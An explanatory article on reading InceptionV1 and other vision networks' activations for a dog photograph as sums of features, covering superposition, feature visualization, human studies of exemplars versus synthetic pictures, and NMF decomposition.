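# Reading an image network's response to a dog photograph as a sum of part features: fur, grass, part of a nose

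## What happens inside an image network when it sees a dog

An image network is a computer program that takes in the pixels of a picture and usually outputs a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "Labrador retriever" or "traffic light". It computes these scores through many layers of arithmetic, each of which produces a long list of numbers. What the numbers stand for depends on training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts millions of weights until the scores come out right. Because no programmer chose their meanings, researchers have to work them out afterwards, which they call interpretability.

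A popular hypothesis in interpretability is that each list of numbers is a weighted sum of features, many of which match things a person could point to in the picture. *Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) gives an invented example in a footnote. When a vision model processes a picture of a dog, the numbers in one of its layers might combine a feature for "dog fur at this part of the picture", another for grassy texture at some position, another for part of a dog's nose, and several more, perhaps including some that humans would find harder to understand.

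They credit the nose example to Neel Nanda's *200 COP in MI* (2023), one post in a series on concrete open problems (COP) in mechanistic interpretability (MI). The post's vision example is a car wheel rather than a dog, but it describes the same general idea. A network computes features, meaning specific properties of its input, and simple features in early layers feed more complex ones in later layers. Nanda guesses that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, so that comparing the activations with that direction gives a number for whether the feature is present.

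### From pixels to a block of numbers

Much of what researchers know about dog features comes from a single network, InceptionV1. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presented it as an entry to that year's ImageNet contest under the team name GoogLeNet, and both names are still used. The network takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, and gives scores for 1,000 classes. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of kinds of dog that such a network has to tell apart at a hundred. Szegedy and colleagues show how fine the distinctions are with pictures of a Siberian husky and an Eskimo dog, which belong to separate classes.

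The first layer runs 64 small detectors over the picture. Each detector is a grid of weights, 7 pixels by 7, with one weight per colour at each pixel. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the grid by the weights and adds up the results. It keeps a positive total and changes a negative one to zero, a step called the ReLU (rectified linear unit). The resulting number is an activation. The detector then moves two pixels and the network repeats the calculation. A detector run at every position is called a channel. Because the weights stay the same, a channel that responds to an edge in the top left corner responds to the same edge at the bottom right. Layers of this kind are called convolutions, and a network that relies on them is a convolutional network.

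The next convolution does the same to the output of the first, but its window spans all the earlier channels at once, so its detectors can combine edges into slightly more complex patterns. After some layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and halves the grid's width and height. From layer 3a onwards, the network consists mostly of what Szegedy and colleagues named Inception modules, which run windows of several sizes side by side and stack the results. Layer 4d, for instance, has 112 channels with a 1×1 window, 288 with a 3×3 window, 64 with a 5×5 window and 64 from a pooling branch, for a total of 528 channels on a 14 by 14 grid.

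*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) depicts such a layer as a three-dimensional block of numbers. Two dimensions give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel. In layer 4d, the block holds 14 × 14 × 528 = 103,488 activations. The 528 activations at any one position form the activation vector for that part of the photograph.

The part of the image that can affect an activation is called its receptive field, and it grows from layer to layer. To find its width, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) starts with one pixel and, for each layer, adds the layer's window width minus one, multiplied by the step sizes of all earlier layers. The table below applies this rule to InceptionV1's widest path. The table's last column draws mainly on the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, which shows what the channels in each layer respond to.

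| Layer | Positions | Channels | Receptive field (pixels across) | Some channels respond to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 7 | edges |
| 3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 59 | textures |
| 4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | 171 | dog eyes |
| 4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | 299 | dogs on a leash |
| 4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | 363 | dog snouts |

A position in 4d still corresponds roughly to a place in the picture, so an activation there can mean "dog fur at this part of the picture". By 4c the receptive field is wider than the picture, and an activation in the middle of the grid could depend on every pixel, but the pixels do not all have equal influence. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) proves that in many cases their influence follows a bell curve, strong at the centre and quickly fading, so the region that matters is only a fraction of the theoretical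 receptive field.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses InceptionV1 because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", so other networks may not be as easy to interpret.

Newer image models are often vision transformers, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). They cut the picture into square patches and process these as a sequence, without convolutions. Each patch has its own activation vector, as each position does in a convolutional network's block of activations, but a single transformer layer can mix information from patches at opposite ends of the picture.

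### The activation as a sum

Four words need fixing before the hypothesis becomes precise. A neuron is one coordinate of the activation vector, which in a convolutional layer means one channel, so 4d has 528 neurons. (Some writers count every cell of the block separately and arrive at far more.) A direction is a fixed recipe for combining neurons, such as 0.8 of one and 0.6 of another, scaled so that the squares of the weights add up to one. A feature is a direction that goes with some property of the image, and the coefficient is the number that tells how strongly the property is present. In the notation of Hänni and colleagues, the activation vector **a** is then

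**a** = c₁**f**₁ + c₂**f**₂ + … + cₖ**f**ₖ, or for short **a** = Σ cⱼ**f**ⱼ,

where the **f**ⱼ are the features, the same for every image, and the cⱼ are the coefficients, which change from image to image. Anyone who runs the network can record **a**. The features and the coefficients are both unknown, and the methods in this field exist to find them.

The meaning of "at this part of the picture" depends on what **a** stands for in the formula. If **a** is the vector for one position, a single fur direction is enough, because the vector's position shows where the fur is. If **a** is the whole block laid out as one list of 103,488 numbers, fur in the top left and fur in the bottom right are two different features. The footnote fits either reading. Most work on image networks uses the vector for one position, because each channel runs the same detector everywhere.

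The formula doesn't imply that detecting fur is simple. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) stresses that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. The network needs several layers of weighing and clipping to get from pixels to fur. The hypothesis is only about how the activations represent the result once the network has computed it.

This hypothesis usually combines three claims: the activation is a sum of feature directions (additivity), only a few of those directions are active on any one image (sparsity), and people can name them (nameability). Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true.

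Being able to write an activation vector as a sum of directions is almost uninformative on its own because, as Hänni and colleagues point out, one can typically write any activation vector as a combination of any *d* directions picked at random, where *d* is the number of neurons. The claim becomes informative when the same directions must work across photographs, with coefficients that track something. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) describes a way to test this using pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect. For example, if grass has a direction, the difference between the activation vectors for a dog on grass and the same dog on sand should point the same way for every dog. This test is stricter than training a classifier to tell grassy pictures from the rest, because the classifier can succeed even when no consistent direction exists.

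Some features seem not to be represented as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features that way. The survey lists counterexamples to the strong version, most of them from language models. In one from vision, handwritten digits in the last layer of the image model DINOv2 appear to correspond to closeness to a central point instead of distance along a line. This doesn't refute the weak version, and Lee and colleagues complain that almost nothing could. They want every claim to specify its model, layer, feature and test images. A claim such as "fur is a direction in layer 4d of InceptionV1, on ImageNet photographs" could be shown to be false.

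Sparsity is the idea that a network can register many properties but any one picture has only a few of them. In the dog photograph, which shows fur and grass, the coefficients for harpsichords and harbours should be zero. The formal definition in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) combines additivity with sparsity and makes no reference to people. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by contrast, starts from a version in which each direction corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, and treats that correspondence as an assumption to be tested.

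It seems right to test whether a network's features are ones people can name, because nothing in the mathematics favours features that have English words. A layer's response to the dog photograph could be a sparse sum of directions that nobody has a name for. The formula would then be correct, but its terms would not be fur, grass and part of a nose. Hänni and colleagues allowed for this in their remark about less understandable features.

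### A worked example with three neurons

Suppose a layer has just three neurons, and three features with these directions:

- fur = (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- grass = (0, 0.6, 0.8)
- nose = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

Each has length one. A position in the dog photograph contains a lot of fur, some grass and a bit of nose, with coefficients 2, 1 and 0.5. The activation vector is

2 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (1.9, 1.8, 1.2).

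Suppose a researcher has the three numbers and wants to work backwards to find how much fur is in them. The natural method is to project the activation onto the fur direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results (the dot product). This gives 1.9 × 0.8 + 1.8 × 0.6 + 1.2 × 0 = 2.6, but the correct amount is 2.

The extra 0.6 comes from the other two features. Grass and fur both use the second neuron, and their directions overlap by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so one unit of grass adds 0.36 to the fur reading. Nose and fur share the first neuron and overlap by 0.48, so half a unit of nose adds another 0.24. Elhage and colleagues call this interference, and it disappears only when the directions are perpendicular.

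| Feature | True coefficient | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | 2.6 |
| Grass | 1 | 2.04 |
| Nose | 0.5 | 2.1 |

The projection for fur is 30 percent too high, which may be tolerable. The projection for the nose is more than four times the nose's true value, which wrongly ranks it above grass. Someone relying on these projections would conclude that all the features are strongly present in the photograph.

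In this case, because the three directions are known, one can solve three equations for the three unknown amounts and recover 2, 1 and 0.5 exactly. With a fourth feature, the solution is no longer unique. Suppose a leash feature has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (1.9, 1.8, 1.2) is still 2 of fur, 1 of grass and 0.5 of nose, but it is also 2 of leash, about 1.17 of nose and about 0.33 of grass, with no fur at all. Both sums use three features, so one cannot pick between them by preferring the sum with fewer active features.

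In a real layer, unlike this one, we have to find the directions ourselves. Hänni and colleagues group the methods for doing this by how many features one expects. Techniques like non-negative matrix factorization make sense if there are no more features than neurons, and sparse autoencoders are the usual tool if there are more.

### More features than neurons

Four features in three neurons is a small example of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, along directions that are not exactly perpendicular. Whether the features get confused with one another depends on how often they occur together.

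In the extreme case, one neuron represents two features, with fur as a positive number and car wheels as a negative one. These values must be taken before the ReLU, which would set the negative ones to zero. A value of 2 means fur, and −1 means wheels. A later layer can separate the two by clipping negative values to zero, using the original value for fur and the sign-flipped value for wheels. This fails only when both are present, since 2 of fur and 1 of wheels leave a value of 1, which looks like a little fur and no wheels. If each feature appears independently in one picture out of a hundred, about two pictures in a hundred contain exactly one of them, and only one in ten thousand contains both. Nanda makes the general argument that these collisions hardly matter when features are rare enough. The clipping is essential, however. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues,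 2026) reports that as two such features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of their variation, while any purely linear readout misses at least half.

Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn such arrangements through training alone. They made up data in which they varied how often each feature was zero, then trained a small network to pass the features through a layer with fewer neurons than features and rebuild the original values with a ReLU at the end. In one version, five features had to pass through two neurons. When the features were active nearly all the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it represented more of them, and in some solutions all five were arranged like the corners of a pentagon. These networks were tiny and the data was synthetic,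 and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what carries over to real networks.

For InceptionV1 there is at least a suggestive case, and it involves dogs. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4c that detects cars, by way of wheels at the bottom of its window and car windows at the top. One would expect the next layer to keep it, or refine it. Instead, the next layer spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs keep out of each other's pictures, later layers can still tell which is which. (A dog with its head out of a car window would be the awkward case.)

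This also suggests correcting the three-neuron example, because fur, grass and dog noses often appear together and so are bad candidates for sharing neurons. A network that packs its features efficiently should keep its representations of fur and noses mostly separate, and let each overlap with those of things that rarely appear near dogs. If so, the main danger in interpreting the response to a real dog photograph would be that an active "dog" neuron stands for part of a car. Grass inflating the fur measurement would be a smaller danger.

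A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. A well-known one in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons, and there are others, but people often treat polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues against this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2024 result in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough of them to give every feature its own.

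The simplest alternative is that the features are perpendicular to each other but tilted relative to the neuron axes. If fur stays at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and grass moves to (−0.6, 0.8, 0), the second neuron responds to both, so it is as polysemantic as before. But 2 of fur plus 1 of grass gives (1, 2, 0), and projecting that onto the two directions returns exactly 2 and 1. Grass alone would require a negative output from the first neuron, which a ReLU cannot produce. Hänni and colleagues suspect for this reason that directions with negative entries are hard for such a network to use.

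If the features in the network's response to a dog photograph are only tilted relative to its neurons, rotating the axes can replace each polysemantic neuron with an axis for a single feature. Projecting the response onto these axes then gives the exact coefficients. If the features are in superposition, no rotation can give each one its own axis, because there are more features than axes. Shi and colleagues report that for a single linear read-out to handle every combination of active features, the number of neurons must grow nearly with the square of the number of features active at once. Methods that exploit sparsity can work with a number of neurons roughly proportional to the number of active features.

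## Seeing what a neuron responds to

A neuron in layer 4a outputs one number at each position of the dog photograph, and a large number could be a response to fur, an eye or the carpet. Researchers usually find out which by looking at pictures that make the number large. They can synthesise such a picture, a technique called feature visualization, or search a dataset for photographs, called exemplars, that have the same effect. Both methods also work for a direction that combines several neurons, using the projection onto that direction instead of the neuron's activation.

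### Making a picture from noise

Feature visualization keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the picture, the reverse of training. It starts from random noise, calculates whether a small increase in each pixel would raise or lower the neuron's activation, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it. After many repetitions, the noise turns into a pattern. *Feature Visualization*, the 2017 article whose method became the usual one for InceptionV1, used 2,560 steps for each picture.

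As a formula, the procedure looks for the picture **x** that maximises

A(**x**) − λR(**x**), where A(**x**) = (1/N) Σₚ aₚ(**x**).

Here aₚ is the neuron's activation at position p, and N is the number of positions (196 in layer 4a), so A is the average activation over the grid. One can also maximise the activation at a single position. R measures how unnatural the picture is by some chosen standard, and λ sets the weight given to R.

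For a neuron in the first layer, we can predict the result without running the procedure. The neuron's activation at a position is a weighted sum of pixel values, so raising a pixel by one raises the activation by that pixel's weight, and the picture drifts towards a copy of the neuron's grid of weights. We can't predict the result this way for deeper neurons, and without R the procedure mostly produces fine-grained static that activates them strongly but resembles nothing recognizable. *Feature Visualization* relates this static to adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny alterations that cause a network to make mistakes, and traces part of it to the layers that pool or that move their window several pixels at a time.

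Removing the static requires regularisation, a constraint that favours more natural pictures. One option is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or to blur the picture at every step, but this also suppresses sharp edges that the neuron may respond to. Another is to shift, rotate and rescale the picture slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The strongest constraint comes from a second model that has learned what photographs look like. This produces the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell which parts are due to the neuron and which to the second model.

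A single synthetic picture can also mislead by being too specific. The picture for neuron 143 in layer 4a looks like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward-curving edges, so anyone labelling the neuron from that picture alone would call it a dog-head detector. *Feature Visualization* then generated several pictures at once, with an added term that rewards differences between them. Some had no eyes, and in one the edges curved upwards, but all had the texture of fur. The exemplars were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron.

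So this is a very good candidate for the "dog fur" in the opening example, though it took several pictures of both kinds to identify it. The extra term, which pushes the pictures to differ from each other, can also add things that have nothing to do with the neuron, such as eyes.

### Photographs that already work

Finding example photographs is simpler than generating images by optimisation. A researcher runs the network on every photograph in a dataset, sorts them by the neuron's activation, and looks at the top ones. These photographs contain no artefacts of optimisation. The researcher can also look further down the ranking at photographs that activate the neuron only moderately, whereas optimisation normally produces only images that activate it extremely strongly.

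The drawback is that photographs also contain things the neuron doesn't respond to. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, give the example of a dog's eye. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so a neuron for eyes and a neuron for faces could have much the same exemplars. The main argument for synthetic pictures in 2017 was that optimisation should avoid this problem by including only what raises the activation. The argument is plausible, but for several years nobody had checked whether it held for people looking at the pictures.

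### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) were the first to check this, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They reasoned that someone who understands a neuron should be able to predict what activates it. On each trial, a participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it least. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the activation ranking. The participant had to pick the one that activated the channel strongly, so guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

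Ten participants were close to chance without any reference pictures. They chose correctly 82 percent of the time with synthetic pictures and 92 percent of the time with exemplars. Their correct answers were also almost four seconds faster on average with exemplars. Borowski and colleagues had included the exemplars only as a baseline and were surprised that they helped more than the synthetic pictures.

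A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between experts and lay people. When participants saw only one strongly activating picture, accuracy fell to 73 percent for exemplars and 64 percent for synthetic pictures. Because people often suspect that published visualizations are chosen for their looks, the team also compared channels that *Feature Visualization* had identified as interpretable with channels drawn at random. Accuracy was slightly higher for the *Feature Visualization* channels, but the difference was not significant.

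Borowski and colleagues accept that testing people on photographs favours exemplars, but argue that people want to understand the network's response to photographs. That seems right for the dog photograph, because a method that explained a neuron's behaviour only on synthetic patterns would not help us read the network's response to it.

The experiment does not show what the participants had understood. They tended to find channels with clear object parts or shapes easy, which gives some support to the idea of part features. But Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when participants got a trial right, and could not explain how the participants had done it.

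### Hiding part of the photograph

A person can match dog photographs with dog photographs without knowing whether the neuron responds to the eye, the fur or the whole animal. Zimmermann and colleagues designed a 2021 experiment to test for this knowledge. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered part of each with a plain square 90 pixels wide, about a sixth of the area of InceptionV1's input. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more.

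If synthetic pictures isolate causes, they should help more here than exemplars do. The team recruited 323 people online and tested channels from nine layers. Each participant saw only one kind of reference picture.

| Reference pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67 percent |
| Exemplars, synthetic and exemplars mixed, or exemplars blurred except for the key patch | 66 to 67 percent |
| None | 60 percent |

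All the pictures helped a little, and the synthetic ones had no significant advantage. Participants could reach the 60 percent without knowing anything about the neuron, because a square over the main object usually reduces the neuron's response more than a square over the sky. Always choosing the copy where the main object is less covered gave a score of 63 percent. Carelessness doesn't explain the low scores, since two of the experimenters took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants.

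This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that synthetic pictures show people what causes an activation, but it is weaker evidence on the question of eyes and faces. A square that size would often hide an eye and much of the face around it, so even a participant who knew which of the two mattered might have no way to show it. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that using squares of a fixed size and shape limits how precisely they could cover the relevant part.

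### Bigger networks and less extreme photographs

Later networks might be easier to read than InceptionV1, which is small and old, because a larger network has more neurons and so less need to store several features in each. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this by giving the two-photograph task to more than 1,900 people, for 767 neurons in nine networks. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million pictures and others on 400 million.

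The differences between networks were small. With exemplars, people scored around 80 percent for every network, and they did no better with any other network than with InceptionV1. They did somewhat worse with the newest designs, a vision transformer and ConvNeXt. Exemplars again helped more than synthetic pictures. Training a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, to withstand adversarial examples made its synthetic pictures more useful, but exemplars still helped much more.

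A harder version of the task matters more for the dog photograph. In all the results so far, the two photographs to choose between came from the very top and bottom of the ranking. For two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and a version trained on captioned pictures, the researchers kept the same reference pictures but took the two photographs from around the 99th and 1st percentiles of the neuron's activations. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the neuron more than 99% of the others do. Yet accuracy dropped steeply with exemplars and fell almost to chance with synthetic pictures. The researchers also tried the 95th and 85th percentiles with exemplars only, and accuracy with exemplars fell further.

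One possible explanation is that a neuron responds to one thing at its strongest activations and to something else at weaker ones, which would make the reference pictures irrelevant to the harder trials. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found only one, which tapered off smoothly. This makes the explanation less likely, though two features could still overlap within one smooth curve.

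An ordinary photograph of a dog will produce extreme activations in very few neurons. Most of the activations will be moderate, and people predict those badly. If the fur neuron's activation is near its maximum, its exemplars are good evidence that the picture contains fur, or at least something that looks like fur. They are much weaker evidence that half that activation means half as much fur.

### Single neurons and learned directions

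All these experiments tested neurons one at a time. If features are directions that combine several neurons, people may have scored low because they were asked about single neurons. *Local vs Distributed Representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested this in ResNet-50. For each of 80 neurons, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated it most, used a method based on non-negative matrix factorization to find ten directions in the layer's response to those photographs, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants then did the two-photograph task for either the neurons or the directions.

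If all the weakly activating references are monkeys, a participant can reject a new photograph of a monkey without knowing what the neuron responds to. To prevent this, the team ran a second version of the experiment in which they matched the subjects of the weakly and strongly activating photographs as closely as they could. A third version added synthetic pictures to the exemplars.

| Version | Participants analysed | Neurons | Directions |
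|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars only | 138 | 78.8 percent | 83.5 percent |
| Exemplars with matched subjects | 133 | 76.2 percent | 85.1 percent |
| Exemplars and synthetic pictures | 122 | 74.1 percent | 80.0 percent |

Participants did better with directions than with neurons each time, and the gap grew in deeper layers. Removing a direction from the activations also lowered the score of the predicted class more than removing a neuron did, except in the earliest group of layers. Matching the pictures' subjects did not shrink the gap, as it should have if participants had simply been exploiting the monkey shortcut. However, Colin and colleagues admit that the matching was only partly successful. They also call the task a loose proxy for interpretability, because people can group pictures correctly without knowing why they belong together. A revised version of the paper appeared in a journal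 in 2026 as *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*.

Other work also supports this. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced the human judges with a program that measures how similar two pictures look. By this measure, the example pictures for directions found by clustering were more alike than those for single neurons. The program agreed with people reasonably well in early layers of ResNet-50 but less well in later ones, where dog parts would be. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older convolutional network, neurons compare badly with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

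*Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in activation space often look interpretable, but less often than neurons do. This suggests that the neuron axes have some special status, and also that a meaningful-looking picture is weak evidence that a direction means anything.

### Guessing by elimination

Some of the same researchers later found that the shortcut was a bigger problem than anyone had measured. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-photograph task but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the exact middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. Participants should have had to guess, but they still got 60.0 percent right for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer. They could apparently use the weakly activating pictures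 to work out what the neuron did not respond to.

ResNet-50 scored higher than that transformer in the 2023 experiment, 83 percent to 80, but the order reverses when the new baselines are subtracted. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline, and the transformer is about 26 above its own. A score of 80 or 90 percent therefore overstates how well people understand a neuron. The size of the correction for InceptionV1 is unknown because the control covered only two networks. The comparison between exemplars and synthetic pictures is safer because the same weakness affected both.

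Colin and colleagues then designed a task that participants couldn't solve by ruling out a wrong answer. Participants saw a synthetic picture for a feature and nine example pictures with heatmaps showing where the feature was active. They then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) describes MACO, the newer method used to make the synthetic pictures. Earlier experiments had averaged each channel over the whole picture, so this task comes closer to testing the claim that there is "dog fur at this part of the picture".

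The features were sparse autoencoder directions from the last or second-to-last layer of six vision transformers. A click scores 50 if the feature's activity at that point is average for the photograph and 100 if it is at its peak. In a separate task, participants described features in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered 377 people in all.

| Network | Trained on | Click score | Confidence in description |
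|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled pictures | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | labelled pictures | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | pictures with text | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | pictures alone | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | pictures with text | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | pictures alone | 71.0 | 3.68 |

People did clearly better than chance for all six models. The four more capable, general-purpose models scored below ViT-B, the network of matching size trained on labelled pictures. This better test therefore supports the 2023 conclusion that progress in vision models doesn't make them easier to interpret, and suggests it may even make them harder. People had the lowest click score on DINOv2 but were most confident about it, so a feature that seems obvious can still be misread.

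The best predictor of a network's score was how compact its features were. People could find features that were active in small, well-defined regions, but often could not find those whose activity spread over the object and its background. A feature for something like a nose should therefore be easier to find than one for the whole scene. The clicking task alone probably doesn't explain this result, because the networks with compact features also got better descriptions. However, with only six networks, one or two could account for much of the correlation, and the 2023 study had found no reliable link between how concentrated a neuron's activity is and how well people predicted it.

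Two smaller studies question people in other ways. *VITAL* (2025) introduces synthetic pictures whose internal statistics resemble those of photographs, and reports that 58 participants found them easier to understand than the output of earlier methods. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* had 21 participants rate a feature's activity as low, medium or high in each of 16 patches of a photograph, which is nearly the same as asking them to estimate the coefficients one by one. The work was slow, taking people an average of 25 minutes for two features, one for bare branches and one for water.

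### Can the synthetic pictures be trusted at all?

The experiments show that people learn less from synthetic pictures than from exemplars. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) go further and claim that the synthetic pictures may have little to do with how a network processes photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues first altered InceptionV1 so that visualizing its output neurons produced any picture they liked, such as the Mona Lisa, while the network classified photographs almost exactly as before. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. This works because synthetic pictures look so unlike photographs that a network can treat them differently. Few people have reason to fear such tampering, and the researchers mainly offer it as a proof of concept that a neuron's visualization can be completely unrelated to what the neuron does with photographs.

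They then looked for a milder version of the same thing in the unaltered network. They used the output neurons because it is known what those stand for. If the synthetic picture for "cat" shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. The team compared the activations layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic pictures scored close to 0 through about the first two thirds of InceptionV1, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

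A synthetic cat can activate the early layers differently from a photographed cat without much harm, since edges and colours may differ for many reasons. A mismatch in the middle layers is more worrying because features such as dog eyes and snouts appear there. If the picture activates the "cat" neuron without activating the parts that photographed cats activate, it doesn't show how the network gets from parts to a cat. The experiment tested only pictures made for output neurons. It didn't test whether a picture made for the fur neuron in layer 4a, which has far fewer layers to pass through, takes the same path as real fur.

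A visualization gives, at best, the picture with the highest activation, and perhaps the one with the lowest. Suppose these activations are 10 and 0, and someone wants to predict the activation for a new photograph. Always answering 5 can never be wrong by more than 5. In the last part of their argument, Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other rule is guaranteed to do better, because for any rule there is a function with the same two extreme pictures and activations for which the rule is off by at least 5 on some picture. No rule is even guaranteed to tell whether a new picture's activation is closer to 10 or to 0. Knowing that the function is a neural network, even one produced by ordinary training, doesn't help. A better guarantee is possible only under assumptions that exclude any realistic network, for example that the function is a straight line with a single input.

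The theorem shows that some network would fool the observer, but a researcher studying one particular network doesn't need a guarantee for every possible function. That network and a particular person may agree well enough, perhaps because both have learned from similar pictures of the world, and experiments can test whether they do. People scored 82 percent with synthetic pictures of InceptionV1, which they could not have done if the pictures were unrelated to the neurons' behaviour on photographs, even if elimination accounts for some of the score.

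I think the reply answers the theorem, but it doesn't restore much confidence in the pictures, because the same kind of experiment found that people performed near chance on slightly less extreme photographs. The agreement is real, but it seems mostly confined to the top of the range. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend the method for exploring a network, though not for confirming a hypothesis about it, and always alongside other evidence such as exemplars. They add that a determined person can manipulate exemplars too.

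## Splitting one dog photograph into a few groups of neurons

Synthetic pictures and exemplars suggest what a single neuron responds to, but a photograph activates many neurons at once. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses a picture of a dog and a cat to try ways of reducing the 103,488 activations in layer 4d of InceptionV1 to something a person can understand.

### The strongest channels at one position

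The simplest way is to look at one position and ignore the weak activations. Code published with the article keeps the four channels with the strongest activations at that position and shows each channel's synthetic picture next to a bar for the size of its activation. The article calls this pairing of activations with pictures a semantic dictionary. Many of the pictures resemble a "floppy ear", a "dog snout" or "fur", so a list of channel numbers becomes roughly a list of dog parts.

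A semantic dictionary treats every neuron as a feature and its activation as the coefficient. With all 528 channels, the sum is exact for any picture, so how well it explains the network's response depends on whether each neuron has one meaning. Polysemantic neurons have several. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, someone who can see the cat in the photograph will take it to mean the cat. They will probably be right, but they know this from the photograph, not from the activation.

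The list also leaves out 524 channels, and the four it includes may be near-duplicates. InceptionV1 has several channels for floppy ears, which seem to differ in how long and droopy the ear is and in what surrounds it. A complete reading would take 196 such lists, one for each position, and many would probably be much like their neighbours. This repetition makes a shorter summary possible, because one can treat a set of channels that tend to be active together over the same part of the picture as a unit.

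### Two small tables instead of a large one

To find such sets, the article lays the block of activations out flat, as a table **A** with a row for each of the 196 positions and a column for each of the 528 channels. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) then looks for two smaller tables whose product comes as close to **A** as possible:

**A** ≈ **SC**, with no negative numbers in **S** or **C**.

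With six groups, **S** has 196 rows and 6 columns, and **C** has 6 rows and 528 columns. Each column of **S** is a map of where one group is active. The matching row of **C** is the group's recipe, which gives the share of each channel in it. The activation vector at position p is then approximately

**a**ₚ ≈ sₚ₁**c**₁ + sₚ₂**c**₂ + … + sₚ₆**c**₆,

which has the same form as the sum of features, with the recipes as directions (apart from their length) and the map values as coefficients. The two small tables hold 4,344 numbers between them, about 4 percent of the original.

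The usual way to compute **C** and **S** is to start from a rough guess, find the best **S** with **C** fixed, then find the best **C** with **S** fixed, and repeat. The fit never gets worse, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is not the best overall.

A tiny invented case shows what the ban on negative numbers does. Take the fur direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the grass direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) from the three-neuron example, and three positions in a photograph:

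| Position | Contents | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's back | 2 of fur | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Edge of the dog | 1 of fur, 1 of grass | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Lawn | 2 of grass | 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

From the nine activations alone, NMF with two groups can recover the fur recipe, with amounts 2, 1 and 0, and the grass recipe, with amounts 0, 1 and 2. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard factorization that allows negative numbers, also rebuilds the table perfectly, but from different pieces. Up to scale, these are (0.8, 1.2, 0.8), with amounts 1, 1 and 1, and (0.8, 0, −0.8), with amounts 1, 0 and −1. SVD therefore represents the lawn as the sum of fur and grass minus the difference between them.

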